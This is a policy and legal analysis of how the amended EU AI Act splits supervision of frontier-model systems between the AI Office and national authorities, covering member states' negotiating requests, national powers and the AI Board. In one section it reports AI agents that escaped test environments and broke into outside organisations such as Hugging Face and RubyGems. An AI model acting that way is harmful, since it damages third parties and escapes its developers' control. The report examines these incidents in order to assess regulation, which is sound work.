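**The Netherlands**, a mid-sized state, feared that AI Office inspectors would enter the premises of national bodies that use AI, such as courts or police forces. It proposed wording under which national authorities would keep their powers alongside the AI Office in four areas: public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It also pointed out that if the AI Office had exclusive powers and decided not to pursue a case, a national authority that suspected a breach could do nothing.

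Sweden was mainly worried about the workload of national authorities. It supported several of the new provisions, but they would require these authorities to assist the AI Office. Sweden could not tell how often the Office would ask for help or whether its requests would take priority over national plans. Under the EU's general law on market surveillance, an authority can refuse a request from another country if it would seriously impair the authority's own work. Sweden asked in three separate places for the same right to refuse requests from the AI Office.

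**Estonia** wanted the AI Office's exclusive powers to apply only to cross-border cases. It doubted that the draft complied with subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. **Czechia** wanted a definition of "undertaking", which the act's article on fines uses for a single offender. It also wanted every national authority, not just the AI Office, to be able to order companies to keep their data. **Portugal** asked how national authorities would find out about serious incidents if providers reported them directly to the AI Office.

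**Malta** and **Slovakia** made narrower requests. Malta wanted the AI Office to ask a national authority for an investigation only when the nature or scale of the case justified it and there was reason to suspect a breach. Slovakia welcomed the draft but wanted national authorities to be able to raise concerns without waiting for the AI Office to ask.

Several large states had doubts too. Poland called the article its second priority and worried about the Commission's access to public bodies' data. Germany supported central supervision of very large platforms and of most systems from providers of models with systemic risk, but it wanted financial supervisors to stay in charge of credit scoring and insurance. Poland, Germany and the Netherlands all feared that the AI Office's share of supervision would keep growing. Poland expected this to happen if a few companies continued to dominate the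 market for models, while Germany and the Netherlands expected it if many more organisations began to build models.

The critics were a mix of small and large states. Austria, Estonia, Ireland, the Netherlands and Poland have about 16% of the EU's population, far too little for a blocking minority. With Germany they would have had about 34%, and one more state the size of Czechia would have been enough. But Germany agreed with much of the proposal, and none of the six had an obvious reason to block an amendment that also postponed the high-risk rules.

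### From the comments to the law

Cyprus's third version, published by the Council of the EU as *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026), came out on 5 March, two days after the last update to the table of comments. It has a longer list of exceptions in Article 75, which leaves national authorities in charge of systems provided by law enforcement, border management and judicial authorities and by certain financial institutions. Agence Europe judged in *EU27 refines position in third draft proposal on revision of AI Act* that it made no substantial changes. That is hard to accept for Article 75, since the exceptions covered some of the areas that Austria, the Netherlands and Germany had named a week earlier.

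In April the critics gained support from the Parliament, which wanted national authorities to be able to step in when the AI Office did not act. For very large platforms, Ireland wanted the home authority to act first and the AI Office to fill the gaps. The Parliament's wording was close to Ireland's, but it had the Commission act first and the home authority fill the gaps. Cyprus asked the ambassadors whether they could accept an end to the AI Office's exclusive powers.

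The powers stayed exclusive. Either too few governments took up the offer or the Parliament gave way. But the adopted text has a procedure that was not in Cyprus's third version. A national authority with good reason to suspect a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the Office must reply within four months.

The table compares the main requests in the Council of the EU's collection of comments with the law that the European Parliament and the Council adopted.

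| State | Request in February 2026 | Adopted text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | On very large platforms, AI Office acts only if the home authority has not | AI Office alone is responsible | Not met |
| Ireland | AI Office consults national authorities before opening an investigation | General duty to consult "where appropriate"; home authority gets notice before an inspection | Partly met |
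| Austria | Policing, migration, borders, justice and democratic processes stay national | Exceptions for systems provided by police and border authorities, and for the administration of justice | Partly met |
| Austria | Prohibited practices stay national | No such exception | Not met |
| Austria | AI Office "shall" consult national authorities, instead of "may" | "Shall" | Met |
| Netherlands (mid-sized) | National powers continue alongside the AI Office's in four sensitive areas | Exceptions for parts of three areas; none for public benefits | Partly met |
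| Sweden | Right to refuse requests for assistance | No such right, though lending staff needs the authority's agreement | Not met |
| Estonia | Exclusive powers only in cross-border cases | No such limit | Not met |
| Czechia | Definition of "undertaking" | Article 75 uses the word without defining it | Not met |
| Czechia | All authorities can order companies to keep data | Extra power for the AI Office only | Not met |
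| Portugal | Clear route for incident reports to national authorities | AI Office forwards them to the state where the provider or its representative is based | Partly met |
| Malta | Conditions on AI Office requests for national investigations | No conditions | Not met |
| Slovakia | National authorities can raise concerns unprompted | Formal request, with a reply within four months | Met |

Governments that wanted to be consulted, to receive information or to keep certain state functions under national control generally got at least part of what they asked for. Those that wanted to limit the AI Office's exclusive powers more generally, or their own duty to help it, got nothing. Some of the partial successes are also narrower than they seem. If an American provider has its legal representative in Dublin and its system causes a serious incident in Porto, the information goes to Ireland under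 the rule on forwarding reports. If OpenAI sells the police a system built on its own model, the exception for law enforcement does not apply, because the police are not the system's provider.

### Why a match does not prove influence

Even when the law fully matches a government's request, that government may not have caused the match. Austria asked for exceptions for policing, borders and justice, but so did the Netherlands, and Poland had related worries about public bodies. Cyprus might have written the same exceptions if Austria had sent no comments. The exceptions did not come from the European Parliament. In the four-column table that the Parliament and the Council of the EU used in the final talks, the Parliament's version has exceptions for regulated products and critical infrastructure but none for police, borders, courts or banks. Those exceptions came from the Council's side and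 appeared within days of the governments' comments, which is good evidence that governments as a group changed the text, but much weaker evidence that any one of them did.

Slovakia's request counts as met, but it is weaker evidence of influence because the change may have been coming anyway. The Parliament had wanted national authorities to be able to act themselves, and a right to ask the AI Office to act is a natural compromise between that and exclusive powers at EU level. The drafters could also draw on the Digital Services Act, which has a similar procedure for national authorities that suspect a very large platform of a breach.

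The EU's two data protection bodies also had some influence. The Council's position reflected some concerns from their joint opinion, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), and Cyprus linked two changes elsewhere in its first compromise to that opinion.

A failed request does not prove that a state was weak, since the request may have been only a bargaining offer. A government that settled a point in an earlier round also has no reason to raise it again.

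A minor dispute over another part of the amendment provides better evidence of influence. Providers of high-risk systems must have a plan for monitoring them after sale, and the Commission is to publish guidance on how to write one. The Commission's proposal set no date for the guidance. Cyprus's second version set 2 December 2027, the day on which the first providers would need their plans. Malta pointed out that companies would get the guidance on the day their plans were due, and asked for 2 June 2027 instead. Denmark and Slovenia asked for the same date. Austria and France also commented on this paragraph, but they asked for a greater role for the AI Board and did not propose changing the deadline.

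The third version set the deadline at 2 September 2027, halfway between the two dates. The Parliament later asked for February, but September is the date in the law. In the Council round that produced the third version, only three smaller states had asked for an earlier date. They gave a reason, and the chair moved in their direction within about a week. The change is hard to explain without their request, which may have succeeded because a large state was unlikely to put any effort into resisting it.

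### Should Brussels supervise these systems?

The main argument for central supervision is consistency. ChatGPT is much the same product in Lisbon and in Tallinn, but without central supervision, a company selling it across the EU could face 27 national authorities that each interpret the same duty differently. The AI Office already supervises the underlying model, so it would have much of the relevant information.

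Expertise is also scarce. The Commission told governments in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) that the AI Office would need 53 posts for the work, while the national authorities would need 117 in total. That is only about four per country, but four people who can test a system built on a frontier model are hard to find, especially for a small regulator. On these grounds, smaller states should welcome the change, because a company the size of Google has less to fear from Malta's authority than from the Commission.

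Germany had a good answer to the argument about consistency. The choice of supervisor now depends on who developed the model rather than on how risky the system is. If OpenAI competed with the recruitment firm in Ljubljana, their products would have different supervisors even though both ran on the same model, did the same job and could do the same harm. Under central supervision, a company is treated more consistently across countries, but competitors within a country may be treated less consistently. Common guidelines would reduce this difference but not remove it.

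Sweden's comments suggest that some of the apparent saving in expertise may not be real. If the AI Office often asks national authorities to carry out inspections for it, those authorities will still need trained staff, and they will have less say over what those staff do.

The Dutch government's case for national supervision rested partly on local knowledge. An official in Brussels may understand language models well but know little about how a Dutch court or benefits office works. The adopted text partly addresses this by keeping public bodies and companies that only use someone else's system under national supervision. It also requires the national market surveillance authority to assist the AI Office when the office needs access to a public authority's data or AI system. But if the provider of a system for benefits offices also made the model, the AI Office assesses whether the provider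 built the system soundly.

Austria's deeper objection was that the AI Office, as part of the Commission, "cannot by any stretch be construed to be independent from political functions". A market surveillance authority can look into the internal processes and data of the bodies it supervises, so Austria argued that one with access to police forces and courts must be free of political control.

The European Commission had already answered the general point in December, arguing that it enforces competition law and other digital laws without a separate agency. It added that the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one, so the same independence requirements do not apply. This second argument explains why the arrangement is legal but does not show that it is safe, because an official who can enter a company's premises and impose fines is open to the same pressures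 whatever the law calls the office. The comparison with competition law is more persuasive, since the Commission has fined large American companies under that law for years, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the AI Office's decisions as it reviews competition decisions.

Relying on the home regulator, as Ireland proposed for large platforms, would replace one possible conflict of interest with another, because the state that hosts a company's European headquarters also collects its taxes and wants to keep its jobs. Critics have long accused Ireland's data protection authority of being too lenient with the technology companies based there.

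A conflict of interest is most worrying when it leads an authority to do nothing, because companies then have no decision to challenge in court. The Commission also conducts the EU's trade talks with the United States, where most of the providers concerned are based, so it might find a case against one of them inconvenient. The Parliament's version of the Act would have let a national authority take over such a case. Under the adopted version, the authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request and is entitled to an explanation if the Office decides not to act.

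## What national authorities can still do about frontier models

The amended AI Act leaves several powers to a national authority worried about a frontier model, including the right to a reasoned answer. Most of these powers apply to the products that companies build on the model. Only the Commission enforces the model provider's duties. Lithuania's authority may therefore be able to take a recruitment tool off the market, but it cannot use the act to make OpenAI change, restrict or withdraw the underlying model.

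### Who supervises what

The table shows how supervision is divided after the 2026 amendment. It follows the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the amended act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Subject | Who supervises the provider | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI model | AI Office, for the Commission (Article 88) | None |
| System whose provider, or another company in the same undertaking, developed the model | AI Office (Article 75(1)(a)) | National authorities supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and some systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide |
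| System built on another company's model | National authority (Article 74) | AI Office, if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine |
| System that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office (Article 75(1)(b)) | None |

National authorities still supervise deployers, the act's term for companies and public bodies that use an AI system, unless the deployer belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. If a Portuguese bank's staff use ChatGPT, the bank answers to a Portuguese authority for that use, and OpenAI answers to the AI Office for how it built the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees EU institutions' own use of AI.

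The exceptions for products, infrastructure and justice depend on a system's purpose and can put a national authority in charge of a frontier developer's own product. If Google sold a diagnostic tool built on Gemini as a medical device, the national authorities that check medical devices would supervise it. National authorities would also supervise a Google system that served as a safety component in an electricity grid or helped judges research the law. The act lists systems meant to influence elections in the same point as systems for courts, but the exception covers only the administration of justice, so the AI Office supervises frontier developers' election systems.

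The exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions is narrow. It applies only when the same organisation, or its corporate group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model, and few police forces train such models. If the Latvian police built a tool on Mistral's model, Latvia would supervise it even without the exception, because the police did not develop the model.

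This exception also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covers such systems "insofar as" they fall under Article 74(6), which applies only to financial institutions. The rules on police and border systems are in Article 74(8), so on a literal reading no police system could meet the condition. A court might apply the condition only to financial institutions, because otherwise the words about police and border authorities would have no effect.

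### Asking the AI Office to act

If Portugal's authority suspects that ChatGPT breaks the act's transparency rules, it can send the AI Office a request under Article 75(2a), but it cannot open its own case against OpenAI. The authority needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for its suspicion. The request goes through the country's single point of contact and must name the company, describe the facts, identify the provisions the company may have broken and explain the grounds for suspicion, including any harm.

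The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months. If it takes the case, it must keep the contact point informed of major developments and the outcome. According to the amendment's preamble, such developments include opening proceedings, imposing a fine and withdrawing the system from the market.

An authority may struggle to send a good request because it has to show sufficient reasons for suspecting a company it no longer has the power to investigate. It therefore depends on complaints, news reports and what it learns from local deployers. Four months is also a long time when a provider may update its product every few weeks. If the AI Office declines, the authority has no further step under Article 75. Its government could try to sue the Commission for failing to act, but the AI Office probably fulfils its duty by giving reasons.

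Article 75a(2) also lets an authority make this kind of request when it has only "reason to suspect" a breach, but sets no deadline for a reply.

Requests about the models themselves are weaker still. Article 88(2) lets an authority ask the Commission to use its powers over a model's provider. The Commission can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate the model (Article 92), and require the provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). But Article 88(2) doesn't require the Commission to reply, let alone within four months. The request must also be necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its own tasks, which mostly concern AI systems rather than models. An official in Tallinn who fears that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon would have to connect that fear to a case the authority is handling.

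Even if the Commission agrees to look into a model, it is unlikely to start with a formal investigation. It describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's preferred first tool, with formal powers in reserve. The act's articles on such dialogues mention only the Office and the provider. A company that builds on the model has its own right under Article 89(2) to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, and the Office has opened a special channel for these complaints. The Ljubljana recruitment firm can therefore report OpenAI without going through a Slovenian authority, though the act sets no deadline for answering the firm either.

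### Getting information about a model

Suppose the Slovenian authority finds that the Ljubljana firm's software ranks women below equally qualified men. The firm's own instructions look neutral, so the cause may lie in OpenAI's model, which the firm knows very little about. If the authority still cannot finish its investigation after making "all appropriate efforts" to get the information it needs, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75(3). The Office must then supply the relevant information within 30 days.

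This right is the strongest that a national authority has concerning a model, because the AI Office must supply information by a short deadline. But the Office decides which information is relevant. If it does not already have the information, it must first get it from the provider, and the article has no separate rule for this. The right also covers only investigations of high-risk systems. Authorities have had little occasion to use it because the main rules for these systems do not apply until December 2027.

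Authorities can also ask the provider for information directly. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a summary of the rules that took effect in August, all model providers must document certain information and give it to competent authorities or to companies that build on the model. But if OpenAI refused to give Slovenia its documentation, only the Commission could penalise it.

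Article 78 requires an authority that receives such information to protect trade secrets and source code, take adequate cybersecurity measures and delete the data when it no longer needs them. Details of a frontier model would be an attractive target for hackers, and a small office may be reluctant to store them.

### Acting against products on the national market

Smaller states have their greatest legal power over systems that one company builds on another's model. Under Article 79, an authority that has sufficient reason to think such a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system violates the act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority can ban or restrict the system on its own market, and must notify the Commission and the other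 member states.

The other authorities and the Commission then have three months to object. If none does, the measure counts as justified, and authorities across the Union must take appropriate restrictive measures of their own. Malta's regulator could therefore start a process that takes a product off the whole EU market, and its decision has the same legal weight as one from Germany.

If even one other national authority objects, the case goes to the Commission, which can also step in on its own if it thinks the measure is contrary to EU law. The Commission has six months from the original notification to decide. If it supports Malta, every member state must act against the product; otherwise, Malta must lift its ban. A smaller state can therefore force the Commission to decide on a product, a power it does not have over models.

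Authorities can also reclassify a system that its provider has wrongly treated as not high-risk (Article 80), and can demand changes to a high-risk system that follows all the rules but is still dangerous (Article 82). They can get full access to the data that a provider used to develop a high-risk system and, as a last resort, to the system's source code (Article 74). Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority and ask it to organise tests (Article 77).

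All of this affects the model only indirectly. If Slovenia banned the Ljubljana firm's software because of a flaw in OpenAI's model, the model would still run in ChatGPT and in thousands of other products. OpenAI might fix the flaw to keep its business customers, but the firm might just switch to Gemini.

Some products built on another company's model are general-purpose tools that a customer could use directly for a high-risk task. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think such a tool breaks the rules, Article 75(2) requires it to evaluate the tool with the AI Office and to inform the AI Board and the other national authorities. This gives a small regulator some technical help but requires more coordination before a decision.

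### Incident reports

The location of a serious incident matters less when the AI Office supervises the system. For most high-risk systems, Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority of the state where it occurred. The provider normally has up to 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, but only ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report and must notify the Commission immediately.

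Reports about systems that the AI Office supervises go to the Office instead, and the victim's country has no automatic right to them, as in the Porto example. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The article does not define when reporting to national authorities is appropriate.

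### Prohibited practices

Authorities can already enforce the act's prohibitions, and the procedure is faster than for other breaches. When an authority restricts a system because of a prohibited practice, the period for objections is 30 days instead of three months, and the Commission has 60 days instead of six months to settle a dispute.

The AI Office enforces the prohibitions against providers under its supervision, but national authorities can still act against most deployers. For example, the newest prohibition covers sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. If an advertising company in Vienna bypasses an image generator's safeguards to make such images, the company breaks the ban even if those safeguards were adequate. An Austrian authority can act against the company, while the AI Office would deal with the generator's provider if that provider also made the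 model.

The act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so if a teenager makes such a picture of a classmate, the case falls under criminal law and other national rules. Companies may face criminal charges too, and states must ensure that nobody receives two criminal punishments for the same conduct.

### Helping with inspections

When the AI Office investigates a system under its supervision, it can ask a national authority to carry out an inspection or other inquiry on its behalf. The authority's officials then use their powers under national law. If a company obstructs an inspection by the Office itself, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary.

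National courts also have a small role. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge can check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask the Office why it suspects a breach, but may not demand its case file or review whether the investigation is necessary.

When the AI Office requests information from a company, it sends a copy to the authority in the state where the company or its legal representative is based. It also notifies that authority before an inspection. This mostly benefits Ireland. Other states at least get notice before the Office bans or withdraws a system from their market. None of these rules lets a national authority block the Office from acting or require it to act.

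They also apply only to systems. When the AI Office investigates a model under Articles 91 to 93, it doesn't have to notify any individual authority, although it must consult the AI Board before evaluating the model.

### What the act excludes

The AI Act leaves national security to the member states. Article 2(3) also excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including those from private companies. Systems that also have other uses remain covered, so the act still applies to ChatGPT even if an army uses it.

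This exclusion lets smaller states such as Estonia decide under their own law which models their armed forces may use. Their intelligence services can also test a frontier model for threats without involving the AI Office. But the exclusion does not oblige OpenAI to cooperate. Estonia also cannot turn every dispute about AI into a national matter, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that a government cannot set aside EU law merely by invoking national security.

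Two exclusions apply to research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, such as a university's experimental model. Article 2(8) matters more for frontier companies. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. This exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, and the excluded activities must still comply with other EU law.

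### If the victim had been in Latvia

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hundreds of agents were involved. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026), OpenAI agents had already infiltrated RubyGems, a software platform, in May. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said the agents had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

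Other companies had similar problems. On 31 July, two days before the AI Office got its powers, Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations during tests (Fortune, 2026). In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York. Suppose instead that OpenAI's agents had broken into a similar company in Riga.

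Latvia's market surveillance authority would probably have learned of the attack from the victim or the news. The ordinary duty to report incidents covers high-risk systems on the market, but these agents were part of an internal test. As a model provider, OpenAI must report to the AI Office, which does not have to pass the report on to the victim's country.

OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in. The act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A stolen password does not obviously fit, although a leak of personal data might. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis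 (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is less sure that the Hugging Face incident was reportable.

The authority could not have acted against OpenAI itself. The company made both the agents and the model, so the AI Office would have been responsible for supervising them if the act applied. OpenAI could also have relied on the exclusion for testing before release. Latvia might have replied that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents reached a server in Riga, because they were then operating in real-world conditions. Article 76 lets an authority suspend real-world testing on its territory after a serious incident. But the act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI's agents had escaped by accident.

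Latvia could still have asked the AI Office to act. If it had sent a formal request about the agents on Monday 3 August, the first working day after the Office got its powers, an answer would have been due by 3 December. The Office might have answered that the agents were not a system covered by the act. Latvia could also have asked the Commission to examine the model, but it would have had no right to a reply. The right to information within 30 days would not have helped, because Latvia would have had no investigation of a high-risk system to complete.

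Cybersecurity law would have given the state more to do in the first few days. Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, medium-sized and large companies in certain sectors, including cloud computing, must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. If the Riga company was covered, Latvia's cyber incident team, CERT.LV, could have helped it contain the attack and warned other countries. If the attack had exposed personal data, the company would normally also have had to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. Because these duties fall on the victim, Latvia could have fined the company for poor security more easily than it could have used the directive against OpenAI.

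Criminal law targets the attacker. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to make breaking into a computer system without permission a crime, at least in cases that are not minor. Latvia would have had jurisdiction because the system was on its territory, even though nobody from OpenAI was there. Its police could have secured the victim's servers and asked the United States for evidence under the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which both countries have joined.

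The prosecutors would have struggled most to prove intent. The directive covers intentional access, and a court cannot convict an AI agent, so they would have had to show that someone at OpenAI meant the agents to break in, or knew that they would and let them continue. The directive also makes a company liable when poor supervision allows someone under its authority to commit an offence for its benefit, but that rule assumes a human offender. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, raised with Soares the related product liability question of whether a company can escape responsibility by showing that it did not want the incident to happen, or whether regulators should assess what it did to prevent it.

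Latvia would have had a larger role under the AI Act if the agents had been part of a security product built on OpenAI's model and sold in Riga by a Lithuanian firm. Latvia could then have evaluated the product itself. Even so, it might have found no breach, because the act's list of high-risk uses does not include security testing as such.

### The response from Brussels

The AI Office began using its powers in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes security requests that went only to selected developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained that the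 Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of the others. The security requests asked how companies protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor use. Separately, the Commission sought more transparency from companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report about RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of the act's scientific panel of independent experts to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

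By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, although the Commission had not opened formal proceedings.

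The requests led to a dispute over the AI Act's exclusion for testing. The Commission told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Some lawyers disagree, because the incidents happened during tests and Article 2(8) excludes "any" testing before release. Gori described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market, and saw no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

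The act's other duties give some support to the Commission's view. A company has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model still in development will fall into the systemic-risk category, which would make little sense if the act did not apply at all to models before their release. But notifying the Commission is a much lighter duty than running every test safely. There is also a practical case for the exclusion, because companies need to test whether a model can hack before they sell it, and they may test less if each accident can lead to a fine.

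The Commission may not need to settle the whole question. If the models in a test were already on the EU market, the exclusion would not cover them. For unreleased models, the Commission could focus on the company's risk assessment instead of the test itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This theory is plausible for a company that already sells powerful models, but the Commission would still have to show that the duty applied to the unreleased model, or that the failure also affected a model on the market.

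Winning that argument would not guarantee an effective remedy. The act's strongest measure is to restrict or withdraw a model from the market, which has little effect on a model that is not on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and is using another. Pandit suggested checking whether companies keep their promises under the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, and clarifying which safeguards regulators could require, such as limits on internet access. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the act, thinks the AI Office already has the necessary powers but needs political backing, money and expertise to use them.

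Fischer and Presta (2026) observed in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that, for now, companies still largely decide what to disclose and when. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc's account of that report, the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had asked, among other things, whether the attacks had affected any organisations based in the EU. If they did, and the Commission decides that the AI Act does not cover the tests, the case would fall to the national authorities that enforce data protection, cybersecurity and criminal law.

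## The AI Board and the committees that write the detailed rules

The AI Act leaves many details to later documents. Implementing acts set out how the Commission applies the law, for example how it gets access to a model it wants to test. Delegated acts change or add to less essential parts of the law, such as the amount of computing above which a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Codes of practice are voluntary, and companies can follow them to show that they comply. The Commission leads the work on all of these, but all 27 governments take part, and in some of the bodies involved Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's.

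### The AI Board

The AI Board's rules of procedure (European Artificial Intelligence Board, 2024) give each state one vote and require a simple majority of members for decisions. Fourteen votes are therefore enough to issue an opinion. The fourteen least populous states could issue one on their own, although they have less than 12% of the EU's population.

However, the Board's opinions do not bind the Commission. The Board also tries to reach consensus first, so formal votes are meant to be a last resort.

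On frontier models, the Board mostly has a right to be heard and informed. The Commission must consult it before evaluating a model but can ignore its advice. Under Article 101, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission tells the Board about fines on model providers only "as appropriate". The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement work was on the Board's agenda in September 2026, a few weeks after the AI Office began to use its powers.

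The AI Office has no vote on the Board, but it calls the meetings, drafts the agenda in consultation with the chair and writes the minutes. A government can suggest another agenda item, but two other governments must join it in a reasoned request before the Office "should" add the item.

The Office also chairs the Board's sub-groups, whose members may elect a national co-chair. One sub-group, the GPAI Steering Group, covers general-purpose models. Others cover subjects such as technical standards and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for testing AI. Two permanent sub-groups bring together the market surveillance authorities and the notifying authorities.

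Smaller states have chaired the Board for most of its existence. Hungary held the chair in late 2024, followed by Poland, Denmark, Cyprus and Ireland, in the same order as the Council presidency. But the chair is a much weaker position than the presidency. Cyprus wrote the compromise texts when it chaired the Council's talks on the 2026 amendment, whereas as chair of the Board it ran meetings for which the AI Office had prepared the papers.

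The rotation is now ending. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* that the Board was supposed to choose a permanent system by January 2026, but governments could not agree in time. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Board endorsed new rules under which it will elect its chair for two years. The rules will apply from the next meeting, in March. Lithuania, which takes over the Council presidency in January, therefore loses the turn it would have had under the old system.

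Electing the chair could help or hurt smaller states, depending on who wins. Under the rotation, each state would have held the chair for six months every thirteen and a half years, which is hardly enough time to learn the job. A respected official from a small country could now serve for two years, but so could one from France or Germany, and small states are no longer guaranteed a turn.

### The codes of practice

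The Board's most important task on frontier models so far has been to assess the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote in 2024 and 2025. Under the original act, the AI Office and the Board had to assess whether the code covered the duties of model providers. If the Office had found it inadequate, the Commission could have written binding common rules instead.

The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice reported to the Board in December 2024. In March 2025, members welcomed the changes in the third draft, but several wanted member states to be consulted more, with more time for it, according to the European Commission's minutes, *AI Board meeting* (2025). The AI Office agreed to present the draft in an online briefing on 3 April. The Office was also due to consult the Board in June, according to *EU AI Act's Code of Practice and summary of training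 content* by the publishers' association STM.

The final code came out on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the Board declared it adequate on 1 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The duties for model providers began to apply the next day. If the Board had refused, companies would have lost their main tool for showing compliance just as they needed it, so even a sceptical government had little reason to object by then.

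No public document shows that a member state changed the code, but this is weak evidence that none did. The March minutes attribute comments to "several AI Board members" without naming them, and the Board agreed at the same meeting that members who want their position in the minutes must ask for it. Outsiders would therefore probably not know if Estonia, for example, had persuaded the drafters to rewrite a paragraph about risk assessment.

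The later code on marking AI-generated content provides slightly better evidence. Its second draft included contributions that member states had sent through the Board, according to the European Commission (2026). This is the nearest documented case of the Board changing a draft. However, independent experts rather than the Commission wrote the draft, and they were also responding to members of the European Parliament and hundreds of other participants. The Commission did not specify which passages the governments had changed. The code also dealt with labels on images and text, not the dangers of frontier models.

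The Board can also influence the Commission's drafts before any formal vote. According to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2026), the Commission told governments in January 2026 that it had developed an implementing act on regulatory sandboxes with the Board's involvement, and that a separate committee was discussing the text. The document gives no details of what the Board contributed.

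### How governments can stop an implementing act

The committee that deals with implementing acts has more formal power than the Board because some of its votes bind the Commission. SpringLex's *Article 98 Committee procedure* reproduces the article that sets it up. That article refers to the "examination procedure" in Article 5 of Regulation 182/2011, the EU's general law on such committees.

1. The Commission sends a draft to the committee, which has one representative from each member state. A Commission official chairs the meeting but cannot vote. Members normally have at least 14 days to study the draft.
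2. Members can suggest changes, and the chair can revise the draft until the vote. The chair must look for a solution with the widest possible support.
3. The committee votes by qualified majority, under the same rule that the Council uses for a Commission proposal.
4. If there is a qualified majority in favour, the Commission must adopt the act. If there is one against, the Commission cannot adopt that draft unless it wins an appeal.
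5. If neither side has a qualified majority, the result is "no opinion", and the Commission may usually adopt the act anyway.

The last step makes a blocking minority much less useful here than in the Council. Thirteen governments can defeat a law in the Council by refusing to support it, but if they refuse to support an implementing act, they only prevent a favourable opinion. Opponents need a qualified majority of their own to get an unfavourable opinion, which means fifteen states with 65% of the population. The twenty smaller states together have only about 26%.

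The Commission may adopt an act after "no opinion", with three exceptions. The first applies when the underlying law forbids it, but the AI Act has no such clause. The second covers certain subjects, including taxation and the protection of human health or safety. The third applies when a simple majority of the committee's members, meaning at least fourteen, votes against the draft. Abstentions do not count towards the fourteen, and votes are not weighted by population.

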